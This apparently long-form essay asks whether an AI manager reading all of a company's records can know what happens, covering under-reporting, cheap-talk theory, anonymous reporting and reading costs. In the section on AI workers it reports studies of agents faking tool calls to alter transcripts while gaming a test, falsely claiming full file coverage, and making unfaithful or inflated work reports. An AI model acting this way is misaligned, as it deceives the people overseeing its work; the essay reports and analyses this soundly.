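A company's data mostly describe the people who still deal with it. Suppose 900 of a shop's customers would rate it four out of five, and 100 would rate it one because they are tired of waiting to be served. The average is 3.7. If the unhappy customers leave, the average rises to 4.0. The manager can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but the people who could explain it no longer fill in the survey.

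The payment data that Dorsey and Botha trust has the same gap, because Block receives no record when a former customer pays through a rival.

Even research on under-reporting can miss people. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found more under-reporting among workers in insecure jobs. The study excluded self-employed people and employees of small companies, so it doesn't measure how many of their injuries go unreported.

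### What silence means

When a site reports no incidents, either nothing happened or nobody reported it. Suppose an incident has probability p in a given month, and staff would report it with probability r. After a month without a report, the probability that there was an incident anyway is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Let p be 20%. If staff report 80% of incidents, as in the best of the studies of reporting to management, a silent month lowers the probability to about 5%. If they report 26%, as in the worst, it lowers it only to about 16%. A manager who assumes good reporting where it is bad will underestimate the risk by a factor of three. (The studies measured reporting by individual workers, so these rates are only illustrative.)

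The archive looks the same in either case, and reading more of it may not reveal r. An archive that seems complete can even make a manager overconfident. An executive who has read one page knows there is a lot they haven't seen. An AI manager that has read every record from a site has no such reason for caution, and if no record mentions a problem, it may take that as good evidence that there isn't one.

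BP's executives took too much reassurance from improving injury rates at the Texas City refinery. In July 2004 the site presented its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, executives later considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and other escapes from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Injury rates mostly reflect simple accidents such as falls, so they would have been a poor guide to the risk of explosions even if everyone had reported every injury, and under-reporting made them even less reliable.

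A manager with a good estimate of p from similar sites can learn something from a long silence. With p at 20%, a site would go twelve months without a report about 12% of the time if staff reported 80% of incidents, but about 89% of the time if they reported only 5%. The silence is about seven times as likely with the lower reporting rate. An AI manager with data from hundreds of sites could notice such a silence and send someone to investigate, though it still wouldn't know what had happened there.

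### How AI could record more

AI makes several of these gaps easier to close. Some facts that seem to be missing are already in a record that nobody has read. At Texas City, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three quarters of startups over the previous five years. The control computer kept the history, and managers had access to it, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the problem. An AI manager could easily have found it in that history.

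*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the 299 harm events found among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff either had not considered the missed events harmful or had not been required to disclose them.

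HHS OIG's *Hospital Identification of Patient Harm Events* (2023) explains that the inspector general identified the harm through its own medical review rather than hospitals' incident reports. Evidence of these events therefore existed, and a model that read patients' notes could probably find many of them. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay. The hospitals should have had records of those injuries, but the nursing homes' managers might not have had access to them.

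AI can also help create records that would not otherwise exist. Software could have transcribed the radio conversation at Texas City and prompted both men to confirm the instruction. Cheap sensors and cameras can cover more of a plant, and the extra recordings are sometimes useful in ways nobody planned. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's supplier had installed a temporary data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and it preserved a large amount of information that helped investigators after the accident.

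More instruments do not guarantee better information, though. The Texas City tower had a level gauge, a separate high-level alarm and a sight glass for checking the level by eye. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge read 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet, the alarm had not sounded, and the glass was too dirty to see through. An AI manager could track recurring faults like these, but someone would still have to fix them.

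Interviews may be the most promising way to learn what people know but have not reported. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 people at the Texas City refinery and interviewed 112. They recorded an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and contractors described hazards they would not have found at other plants nearby. An AI interviewer could question every worker each week and follow up on vague answers, at much lower cost. But workers who fear punishment may be no more candid with their employer's AI than with their supervisor. The consultants delivered their findings two months before the explosion, and the refinery's leaders accepted them, so better information alone was not enough to prevent it.

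Dorsey and Botha make the broadest claim for existing records, writing of Block, "Everything we do creates artifacts." That may be close to true of code, but a written record of a meeting doesn't include the doubt that an engineer kept to herself. And if a decision depends on something that Dorsey and Botha leave to people to sense, such as trust between colleagues, someone has to notice it and summarize it for the system. According to the bandwidth argument, such human summaries should be unnecessary.

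In response to Polanyi, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can learn from traces of expert work, including records of where experts look. This is an advance, but it gives the AI the expert's skill, not the facts needed to apply it. A model might learn from an experienced fitter what a failing pump sounds like, but it would still need a microphone beside a particular pump to detect whether that pump is failing today.

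In rare cases, such as unusual medical diagnoses, they expect people's advantage to shrink as models learn to generalise from fewer examples. That seems likely. Better generalisation would help a model recognise an unusual fault, but only if the fault had left some trace in its records.

### Inferring a fact and observing it

A good reader can sometimes infer an unrecorded fact from other records. At Three Mile Island, the pipe below the stuck valve reached 285°F. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, but a slow leak had often kept the pipe near that temperature. The shift supervisor, who remembered a reading of about 230°F, thought the heat was left over from when the valve first opened. Water was also collecting on the floor of the reactor building, and the pressure in the cooling system was falling. A model that combined these signs might have identified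 the open valve within minutes.

At Texas City, subtracting the flow of liquid out of the tower from the flow in would have shown that the tower was filling, whatever the level gauge read. The control system displayed the two flows on different screens and did not compare them. AI managers should be good at making such comparisons, so they should sometimes be able to infer a missing measurement from other data.

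But an inference depends on assumptions about how the evidence came about. The operators at Three Mile Island also made an inference when they took a high level in the pressuriser to mean that the reactor had enough water. That rule was sound until conditions became abnormal, which was when they most needed it. A direct measurement usually rests on fewer assumptions, although it can also be wrong, as the gauge at Texas City was. An AI manager should therefore record which facts it has observed and which it has inferred, because otherwise a guess in its process model can look just like a measurement.

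A manager can sometimes estimate how many events went unrecorded without learning what happened in them. Suppose staff at a factory report 40 injuries in a year, the local clinic treats 50, and 20 appear in both sets of records. Staff reported 20 of the clinic's 50 cases, or 40%. If they were equally likely to report injuries that the clinic never saw, their 40 reports are about 40% of all injuries, which puts the total at about 100. The two sets of records contain 70 different injuries, so about 30 are in neither. The true number is probably higher, because minor injuries are likely to be missing from both. The manager still doesn't know who was hurt in the unrecorded cases, or how.

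To find out what was never recorded, someone has to go and look, or change something and watch what happens. The operators at Three Mile Island could have tested whether the relief valve was open by closing a backup valve in the same line. When they finally closed it, the leak stopped and the pressure began to rise. One of them later testified that they did so because they could think of nothing else to try.

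## Records shaped by those who write them

People record many facts in their own words, and they often care what the reader will do next. A site manager may describe a roof as worse than it is to get a bigger repair budget, or as better than it is to avoid an inspection. Reading the records faster does not help, because the information is lost when they are written. In one economic model, how much such a writer reveals depends on how far the writer's interests differ from the reader's.

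### Why a biased sender stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard simple case, which a repair budget can illustrate.

Suppose a site needs repairs costing ω million dollars, where ω is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. The site manager knows ω, but head office does not. Head office wants to grant exactly ω, while the manager wants ω + b, where b is the manager's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the grant and the amount it wanted. The manager can send any message without penalty, and head office cannot check it.

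Suppose b is 0.05, or $50,000. If head office believed exact figures, a manager who needed $400,000 would ask for $450,000. Head office would learn to deduct $50,000, and the manager would then ask for $500,000. The exaggeration would never settle at a fixed amount.

Broad categories can survive where exact figures cannot, because the next category up may bring far too much money. Suppose head office responds to each category by granting the midpoint of the range it covers. Take two neighbouring ranges, of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, that meet at t. A manager whose need is exactly t must be indifferent between them, so the manager's ideal grant, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2. This gives

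ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If n ranges fill the whole scale, the lowest has length

(1 − 2n(n−1)b) / n,

which is positive only when 2n(n−1)b is below 1. The largest n that meets this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages the sender can usefully send. With b at 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so there can be only three.

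"Small" covers needs up to $133,000, "medium" those up to $467,000, and "large" those up to $1 million. Head office responds with about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. The manager who needs $400,000 would like $450,000. Saying "medium" brings $150,000 too little, while saying "large" would bring $283,000 too much, so the manager picks "medium", which is accurate.

Head office's typical error (the root mean square) is then about $126,000, although the two sides disagree by only $50,000. The manager loses from this too, and would prove the exact figure if that were possible. With a bias of $10,000 the manager could use seven messages, and with a bias of $250,000 or more the manager could tell head office nothing useful.

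Nothing in the calculation depends on how much the receiver can read. An AI manager could accept a million words from the site manager and still learn only which of three ranges the answer lies in. Three is also a maximum, since head office might ignore the messages altogether. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, replaced. The theorem itself was correct.)

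In laboratory versions of the game that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, players reveal less as their interests diverge, but they often reveal more than the model predicts. The model also assumes that head office has no other source of information. If head office can send a surveyor or read a moisture sensor in the roof, exaggeration becomes risky.

### By-products and composed records

Unlike a budget request, a moisture reading is not written to persuade anyone. Payments, machine logs and door-badge entries are by-products of something a person or machine was doing anyway. Status notes and incident reports are composed records, which someone wrote for a reader. A rough way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the person would have acted the same way if nobody were going to read the record.

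Raw access bypasses the middle manager's filter in both cases. In the ten-site company, an AI manager that read every inspection log and every supervisor's weekly note would see whatever the regional managers had left out. This is a gain, especially if the regional managers had more to hide than the supervisors did. But the supervisors had already decided what to put in their notes, and no rawer version of those notes exists.

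By this test, Dorsey and Botha have a good case for calling money the most honest signal. Customers lose nothing by falsely telling a survey that they would pay for a service, but they have to spend money to send the same false signal by paying. Because payments cost the sender money, the Crawford-Sobel limit does not apply to them.

Still, a payment shows that money moved, and the reason often isn't in the record. A restaurant that pays its suppliers late may be short of cash or driving a hard bargain. Payment records also become less reliable when people can gain by manipulating them. In Dorsey and Botha's example, the system offers a restaurant a loan based on its cash flow. An owner who knew this could inflate the restaurant's sales by buying meals with their own card. If card fees were 3%, $10,000 of fake sales would cost $300, which might be a cheap way to qualify for a loan.

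Their model of the company mixes records that are by-products of work with records people write to describe it. Code is close to a by-product, because it has to run whatever its author wants a manager to think. Records of progress are mostly written descriptions. An engineer decides when to report a task as blocked, and may wait a week in the hope of fixing the problem first.

### When people know who is reading

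Data logged as a by-product of work can come to resemble records that people compose, once they learn that a manager acts on it. If an AI manager ranks support staff by how quickly they close tickets, staff can close tickets early and open new ones for the same problem. The log will still record every click accurately, but it will make the service look faster than it is.

People already tell different readers different things. Many of the injured American workers told researchers, who had no power over their jobs, what they had kept from management.

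An extra reader can also make a note vaguer for everyone. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to messages that witnesses can see. The sender's concerns about the witnesses contribute to an "effective bias", and a larger effective bias allows fewer distinct messages. Suppose a fitter writes handover notes for the next shift with a bias of 0.01, which allows seven grades of seriousness. An AI manager that also sets bonuses then begins to read the notes, and the fitter's effective bias rises to 0.05. The notes can now distinguish only three grades, for the next shift as well as for the manager.

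British Airways offers an older example of how an employer can monitor skilled staff without setting them against the system. The psychologist James Reason describes it in the chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture* of *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In the 1990s the airline scanned the flight data recorder of every flight for events outside safe limits. The data were a by-product of flying, so the airline did not depend on pilots to report these events. It still guaranteed the crews anonymity. Technical managers and representatives of the pilots' union discussed the more serious events each month, and if an event needed follow-up, the union representative spoke to the crew without telling management who they were.

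The injury studies and the airline's scheme show that who reads a record affects what staff write in it. But neither measures how staff would behave under an AI manager, which could read far more of what they write than any supervisor does.

Some AI workers have tampered with the record itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) relays an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect transcripts of their work and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that show what an agent did. A transcript is normally a by-product of the work, but it stops being one if the worker can edit it.

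### Removing names to get more reports

Aviation has long had a way to address workers' fear of the people who read their reports. Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected incident reports from pilots and other aviation staff, including reports of their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish anyone, as that power belongs to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

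When a report arrives, analysts screen out accidents, criminal behaviour and anything without safety content. They code the rest and phone the reporter to confirm receipt and the removal of identities. After a quality check, staff enter the information into a database and destroy the original. Full removal of identities covers the date, time, flight number and airline as well as people's names.

To encourage reporting, the FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their certificates over a violation they report to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

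Reports that are anonymous from the start have drawbacks, according to two specialists cited by Reason who helped to run reporting schemes, Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways. Analysts cannot go back to the reporter with questions, and managers can more easily dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker. ASRS therefore keeps the name just long enough to call the reporter.

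Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000, with over 30,000 in 1995. At British Airways, pilots put their names on ordinary safety reports, but the company promised not to discipline them except in rare cases of recklessness. The filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. A separate confidential questionnaire about human error received 550 usable responses in its first year.

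These figures suggest that protection works, but they do not show how much of the rise came from removing names, because the schemes also offered limited immunity, a quick form and newsletters that showed reporters what had changed. More reports do not guarantee fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish scheme that brought in more suggestions from the workforce without a significant fall in the accident rate. After staff were trained to recognise incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents were as frequent as before.

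ASRS discards part of every report and still ends up with more information, because what people write depends on what will happen to it. If an airline's pilots would send 300 reports a year to a protected scheme but only 100 to one that management could read in full, the protected scheme yields more as long as each report keeps over a third of its useful detail. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which compares a summary with the records it came from and takes those records as given.

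Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found a related effect in Crawford and Sobel's model when they added a small chance that a random message replaces the one sent. With a bias of 0.1 and no noise, the sender can use only two messages, and the receiver's average squared error is 0.0308. If one message in 126 is replaced at random, the sender can use a third message, and the error falls to 0.0300.

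Noise helps by changing the receiver's response, not by making the sender fear punishment. A receiver who gets a "low" message must allow for the chance that it is a mistake, so they choose a somewhat higher action. That action is closer to what the sender wanted, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. The improvement in this example is under 3%, because the lost messages and the receiver's added doubt cancel most of the gain. But when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, the sender can communicate useful information only with noise.

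An AI manager with access to everything could undo this protection, even if nobody intended it. It might work out who wrote a report, even with the names removed, by matching the incident described to a staff rota, a maintenance log and a weather record. O'Leary and Chappell warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. A company that wants candid reports may therefore have to keep the originals from its AI manager and let an outside body pass on versions that are hard to trace.

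AI could do much of that body's work. In 1995 British Airways replaced the yes/no items in its confidential questionnaire with open questions. The answers revealed issues that the old form had missed, but a dozen volunteer analysts were needed to read them. A language model could read such answers, ask follow-up questions and remove identifying details, as long as someone other than the reporter's employer ran it.

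### Whether AI workers have a bias

If AI systems do both the work and the managing, perhaps none of them would have a reason to hide anything. Dwarkesh Patel argues that a firm staffed by copies of one AI would have "no principal-agent problem", meaning no employees with goals other than the firm's profit. In Crawford and Sobel's model, b, the difference between the sender's and receiver's interests, would then be zero, and the sender could reveal everything.

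Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested AI models in the sender's role, with results that partly favour Patel. They gave eight models a state, a bias and a payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. With no hint about the theory, the models typically announced the true state plus their bias rather than a broad category, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their average scores across the positive biases ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, compared with the 0.18 to 0.53 possible under the theory. These averages leave out one model that often broke the required format. However, the simulated receiver had already learned how to decode each sender's messages, so vagueness would not have helped the sender. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness helps them.

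Reports on real work are less reassuring. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security faults. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, so the model had room for all of them. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still failed to cover at least one file. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and the rest did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file.

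In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, helpers that the main agent starts and directs. Delegation made reviews more complete. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand unusual thoroughness, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work, but the problem is still common in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. That share grew over time, even as such episodes became less frequent. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing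 and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports against the agents' own logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent announced that a fix was live and healthy based on a health check of an older version.

The errors also tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build and improve other agents, all nine reports that the record failed to support had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. This looks like a bias towards seeming finished, whether or not anything like intention is behind it. It also suggests that an AI manager could sensibly accept admissions of failure but check claims of success.

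Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because a grader that cannot tell finished work from a convincing report will reward both. They do not test this explanation, but it points to a gap in Patel's argument. Copies of one AI may well share an aim, but that aim comes from training and may not match the firm's. If every copy has learned to make its own task look complete, making more copies won't produce more candid reports.

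AI workers have a great advantage over people because their work usually leaves a detailed log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with that log. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. This strongly supports giving AI managers access to raw logs, since a manager with only the report would have nothing to compare it with.

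The researchers also examined a separate set of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They could not classify 56 of these because the logs did not show the state of the work. They warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it, and that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

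If an AI worker reports that it has checked every valve reading, its manager can look in the log to see which readings it opened. Human work rarely leaves a log this good, so a manager may have only a fitter's word that every valve was checked.

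## How much there is to read and what reading it costs

An AI manager can check a worker's report against the raw log only if it can afford to read the log. For a few hundred dollars a day, current models could read everything written by the staff of a company with several thousand employees. Reading all the data the company's machines generate would cost far more.

### Windows and prices

Language models read text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and developers charge per million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current models, all with context windows of one million tokens, at input prices from $0.10 to $8 per million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1.05 million tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000, and a price of $10. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with the same window and a price of $8, according to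 TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Radar Digital's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon* reports a window of one million tokens for that model, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists its input price as $3.

Context windows grew quickly and then levelled off. The programmer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, notes that Google's Gemini 1.0 accepted about 31,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted just over a million by March 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic reached about a million in 2025, and all three developers' current models still have windows of about that size. Meta claimed 10 million for one of its Llama 4 models in 2025.

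### Fifty gigabytes in six days

In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues tested how well AI agents find faults in a running online shop. The shop consists of 19 small services and produced more than 50 GB of telemetry in six days.

English text takes up about four bytes per token. At that rate, 50 GB is 12.5 billion tokens, enough to fill 12,500 windows of a million tokens each. At $5 per million, the price of Anthropic's Opus models until the latest one, reading it all once would cost $62,500. Opus 5.5 costs $4, which brings the bill down to $50,000. Other current models range much more widely:

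| Model | Input price per million tokens | One reading of 12.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $100,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, or $16 in prompts over 272,000 tokens | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $50,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $37,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $25,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, or $0.50 above 100,000 tokens | $1,250 to $6,250 |

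The higher Haiku price comes from ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*. These totals leave out the model's output, which would add little. If Opus 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of notes on each window, at $20 per million tokens, the notes would cost $250 in total.

The token count could easily be off by a factor of two. Four bytes per token is a rule of thumb for prose, but telemetry is full of timestamps, numbers and long random identifiers, which models split into shorter pieces. At two bytes per token, the data would contain 25 billion tokens, and every total in the table would double. The count also depends on how the shop stored its data. Compressed files would expand to more than 50 GB of text, but some of the 50 GB might be database indexes that nobody needs to read.

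### Compared with a person

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. At that pace, reading the shop's six days of telemetry would take about 78,000 working days, or more than 300 years. At $40 an hour, reading a million tokens would cost an employer $2,000, which is 500 times the price of Opus 5.5.

Even with this large advantage, reading everything isn't affordable. At Opus 5.5's price, an AI manager that read all of the shop's telemetry as it arrived would cost about $3 million a year. A company with 1,000 services that each produced data at the same rate would pay about $160 million. Haiku 5.5 could read that company's data for about $4 million, using short prompts. Gong and colleagues note that real systems usually produce considerably more telemetry than theirs.

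People write much less than machines do. Block has fewer than 6,000 employees. If each wrote 5,000 words every working day, which is surely too high, they would produce 40 million tokens a day. Opus 5.5 could read this for $160 a day, while a person would need a working year to read one day's output. AI can therefore already read the volume of written discussions, designs and status notes that Dorsey and Botha's plan requires.

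The amount to read grows quickly when a company records more of what happens. Google Cloud counts each image as 258 tokens in its live conversation service. At that rate, one camera sending a frame every second would produce about 22 million tokens a day, over half of what Block's whole staff produces in this example.

Patel imagines a budget of $100 billion a year for Google's central AI. At Opus 5.5's price, that would pay for one reading of everything produced by about 33,000 systems like the test shop. Each of Google's services presumably produces more telemetry than the test shop, though, because it handles far more traffic. Few other companies could spend anywhere near $100 billion a year on reading.

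### Why cost can grow faster than length

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of a text to the rest. In full attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of n tokens therefore needs about

n²/2

comparisons in each layer of the model that works this way. For 100,000 tokens this is 5 billion comparisons, and for a million it is 500 billion. The text is ten times longer, but the attention work is a hundred times greater. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length, so the squared part matters little in short prompts and increasingly in long ones.

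Splitting the text reduces the computation needed to read it. If a model reads a million tokens as ten separate prompts of 100,000, it makes 50 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion, because it skips the 450 billion between tokens in different prompts. If a software update appears in one prompt and the fault it caused appears in another, the model never compares the two directly. With the shop's telemetry split into 12,500 windows, more than 99.99% of the possible comparisons are between tokens in different windows.

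The research group Epoch AI measured how this affects reading time. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made from old books, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each prompt had a new random number near the start so that the model couldn't reuse work from an earlier request. Epoch AI turned reasoning off, asked for the single word "OK", and timed how long the first word took to arrive.

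The GPT models took longer to process each extra stretch of text as the prompt grew. Adding 10,000 tokens delayed Terra's answer by 0.07 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and by 0.22 seconds when it was a million. The same addition delayed Claude Sonnet 5's answer by 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Opus 5's times were noisier but also fitted a straight line. Epoch AI found the same difference between the GPT and Claude models with three methods of adjusting for delays on the developers' servers, and concluded that full attention probably plays a much smaller part in processing long prompts in Claude than in GPT.

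Reading times differ modestly between models within today's context windows. Epoch AI's fitted curves put the time to read a million tokens at about 13 seconds for Sonnet 5, 14 for Terra, and 23 for Sol and Opus 5. The gap would matter much more with larger windows. At 10 million tokens, the same curves give just over two minutes for Sonnet 5 and about 19 minutes for Sol. Epoch AI treats such figures as a stress test because nobody has measured these models at that length.

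Some of OpenAI's newer models follow the older curve and others don't. GPT-6 Astra's reading time still grows faster than prompt length, but the part of reading time that grows with the square of prompt length is 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol is slower than GPT-6 Sol on short prompts but 13% faster at about 850,000 tokens.

Developers have several ways to reduce the part of the computation that grows with the square of the input's length. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, and sliding-window attention compares it with a fixed number of recent ones. Linear attention carries forward a fixed-size record instead of going back over every earlier token. Epoch AI mentions Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which use three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention and so cut the squared part to a quarter. The fixed-size record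 is also a lossy summary, though it forms inside the model, and the remaining full-attention layers can make up for some of what it loses.

Caching also lowers the cost of reading. The developer stores the intermediate results from a text the model has already read and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price. An AI manager could therefore ask a new question about the same million tokens for 20 cents plus the cost of the answer.

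Caching helps only when the same text is read again, and new telemetry is always arriving. Caching also requires the beginning of the prompt to stay the same. To hold just the latest hour of logs in its prompt, a manager would have to keep dropping the oldest lines, and everything after them would then count as new text.

Even stored text becomes expensive when an agent works in many steps, because each step is billed for the whole context. In an Epoch AI example using Opus 5's prices, a request costs $0.45 with 900,000 stored tokens and $0.05 with 100,000, which comes to $450 and $50 over 1,000 steps. By default, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, replaces its earlier working record with a summary before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the models accept far more. Cost can therefore be a reason to summarize even when the full record would fit.

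### Reading before the situation changes

A controller has to finish reading while there is still time to act. The test shop produced about 24,000 tokens a second, enough to fill a million-token context window in about 41 seconds. According to Epoch AI's figures, Sonnet 5 can read a window in 13 seconds, so a single copy could keep up with all 19 of the shop's services.

Thirteen seconds is a minimum, because the models in Epoch AI's test only had to answer "OK". An AI manager would need more time to work out what the records meant and decide what to do.

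Developers also limit how much each customer can read. OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra range from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute, depending on how much the customer uses and spends. Reading the shop's six days of telemetry would take a little over five hours at the highest limit. The reader could not keep up at the lowest limit, because the shop produces 1.45 million tokens a minute.

If records arrive at a rate r and the manager reads them in order at a lower rate m, then after a time t it is reading records that are

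t(1 − m/r)

old. With m at 1 million and r at 1.45 million, the manager would be more than seven hours behind after one day and about fifteen after two. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell behind in the same way. An AI manager could skip ahead to the newest records, but then it would no longer be reading everything.

Faster processing also costs more. According to TrustList, OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price when it has up to two hours to finish the work and 40% off when it has up to eight. It charges double the standard price for fast mode. With short prompts, one reading of the shop's telemetry would cost $60,000 with the eight-hour option and $200,000 in fast mode.

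The acceptable delay depends on the process. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for over two hours, so a reader that took ten minutes to combine the signs could have prevented much of the damage. A delay of 13 seconds would have been far too long for the Mars Polar Lander. A company that reads its telemetry overnight can still find slow trends and recurring faults, but it needs simpler and faster checks for anything that can go wrong within the hour.

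### Cheaper models, parallel readers and code

Token prices are falling, which is one argument for expecting AI managers to read everything. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens, and Opus 5.5 costs $4. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced both models at half their predecessors' rates or less, with Luna at $0.10. But Google's price for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon doubled to $4 on 1 December, when a promotion ended.

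If the volume of records stays the same, lower prices remove the cost limit. At Luna's price, one reading of the shop's telemetry costs $1,250, which many companies would gladly pay to investigate a serious failure. But the volume may grow, and if it doubles while the price halves, the bill stays the same. Engineers who keep 1% of their traces could decide to keep them all once a model can read them, and would then have a hundred times as many. AI workers also add detailed logs of their own.

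The cheapest models are also less capable. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume tasks such as classification and extraction, and Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning. A company could combine the two by having Haiku read everything and pass the most interesting 1% to Fable. That would cost about $2,250 for the shop's six days, compared with $100,000 for Fable alone. But Haiku would then select what Fable sees, much as a first-line manager does for an executive. Fable could go back to the raw records, which an executive rarely has time to do, but it would do so only if something looked odd.

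Reading in parallel can solve the time problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to divide work among subagents that run at the same time. With enough capacity, 12,500 copies could each read one window of the shop's telemetry and finish in under a minute. The total price would be the same, because the company pays for every token no matter which copy reads it.

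Each copy would then have read only one part in 12,500 of the material, so something has to combine their findings. For a lead agent to take in all their reports at once, in a window of a million tokens, each report could be at most 80 tokens long, or about 60 words. The lead agent would read one token for every 12,500 that its subagents had read. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 workers, the chief executive read one word for every thousand that the first-line managers read, though those managers had not read all the raw records either. With parallel reading, the limit is therefore how much the lead agent can combine. It can read the reports in several batches or ask for more detail, but it still can't hold everything at once.

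Code is the best way to analyze numerical data. A short program can process billions of rows to calculate the failure rate at each of ten sites or test whether failures cluster on the night shift. The model has to read only the program's output, so the reading limit almost disappears for questions like these. The agents in Gong and colleagues' test similarly used search and monitoring tools to query the telemetry instead of reading all 50 GB.

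Code can also shrink repetitive text. Suppose the shop's logs consist mostly of 10,000 standard messages, each repeated with only the times and numbers changed. A program could list each message once with its count. At 50 tokens per message, the list would take up half a window. This is aggregation again, because the list omits the order of the messages. But the original logs still exist, so a manager that needed the order could query them.

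A query returns only what the manager requests, so the manager has to know what to look for. A search for "timeout" will miss a note that the page hung, and a count of failures by shift won't show that they all involved the same batch of parts. A model reading the records themselves might notice something nobody thought to search for. For most machine data, a company can afford such open-ended reading only on a sample, or with its cheapest models.

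## What models miss in long inputs

A model given a million tokens may not use them all. The context window only limits how much text the model can accept, and the model may still answer as if a note in that text were not there.

Suppose the ten-site company puts a month of shift notes into one prompt. Its AI manager may have to find a fact someone asks for, such as the date staff at site seven last tested a relief valve. It may have to work out a total, such as how many notes describe a leak, which means judging every note and keeping count. It should also notice important things nobody asked about, such as a fitter's remark that the floor by pump four was wet again.

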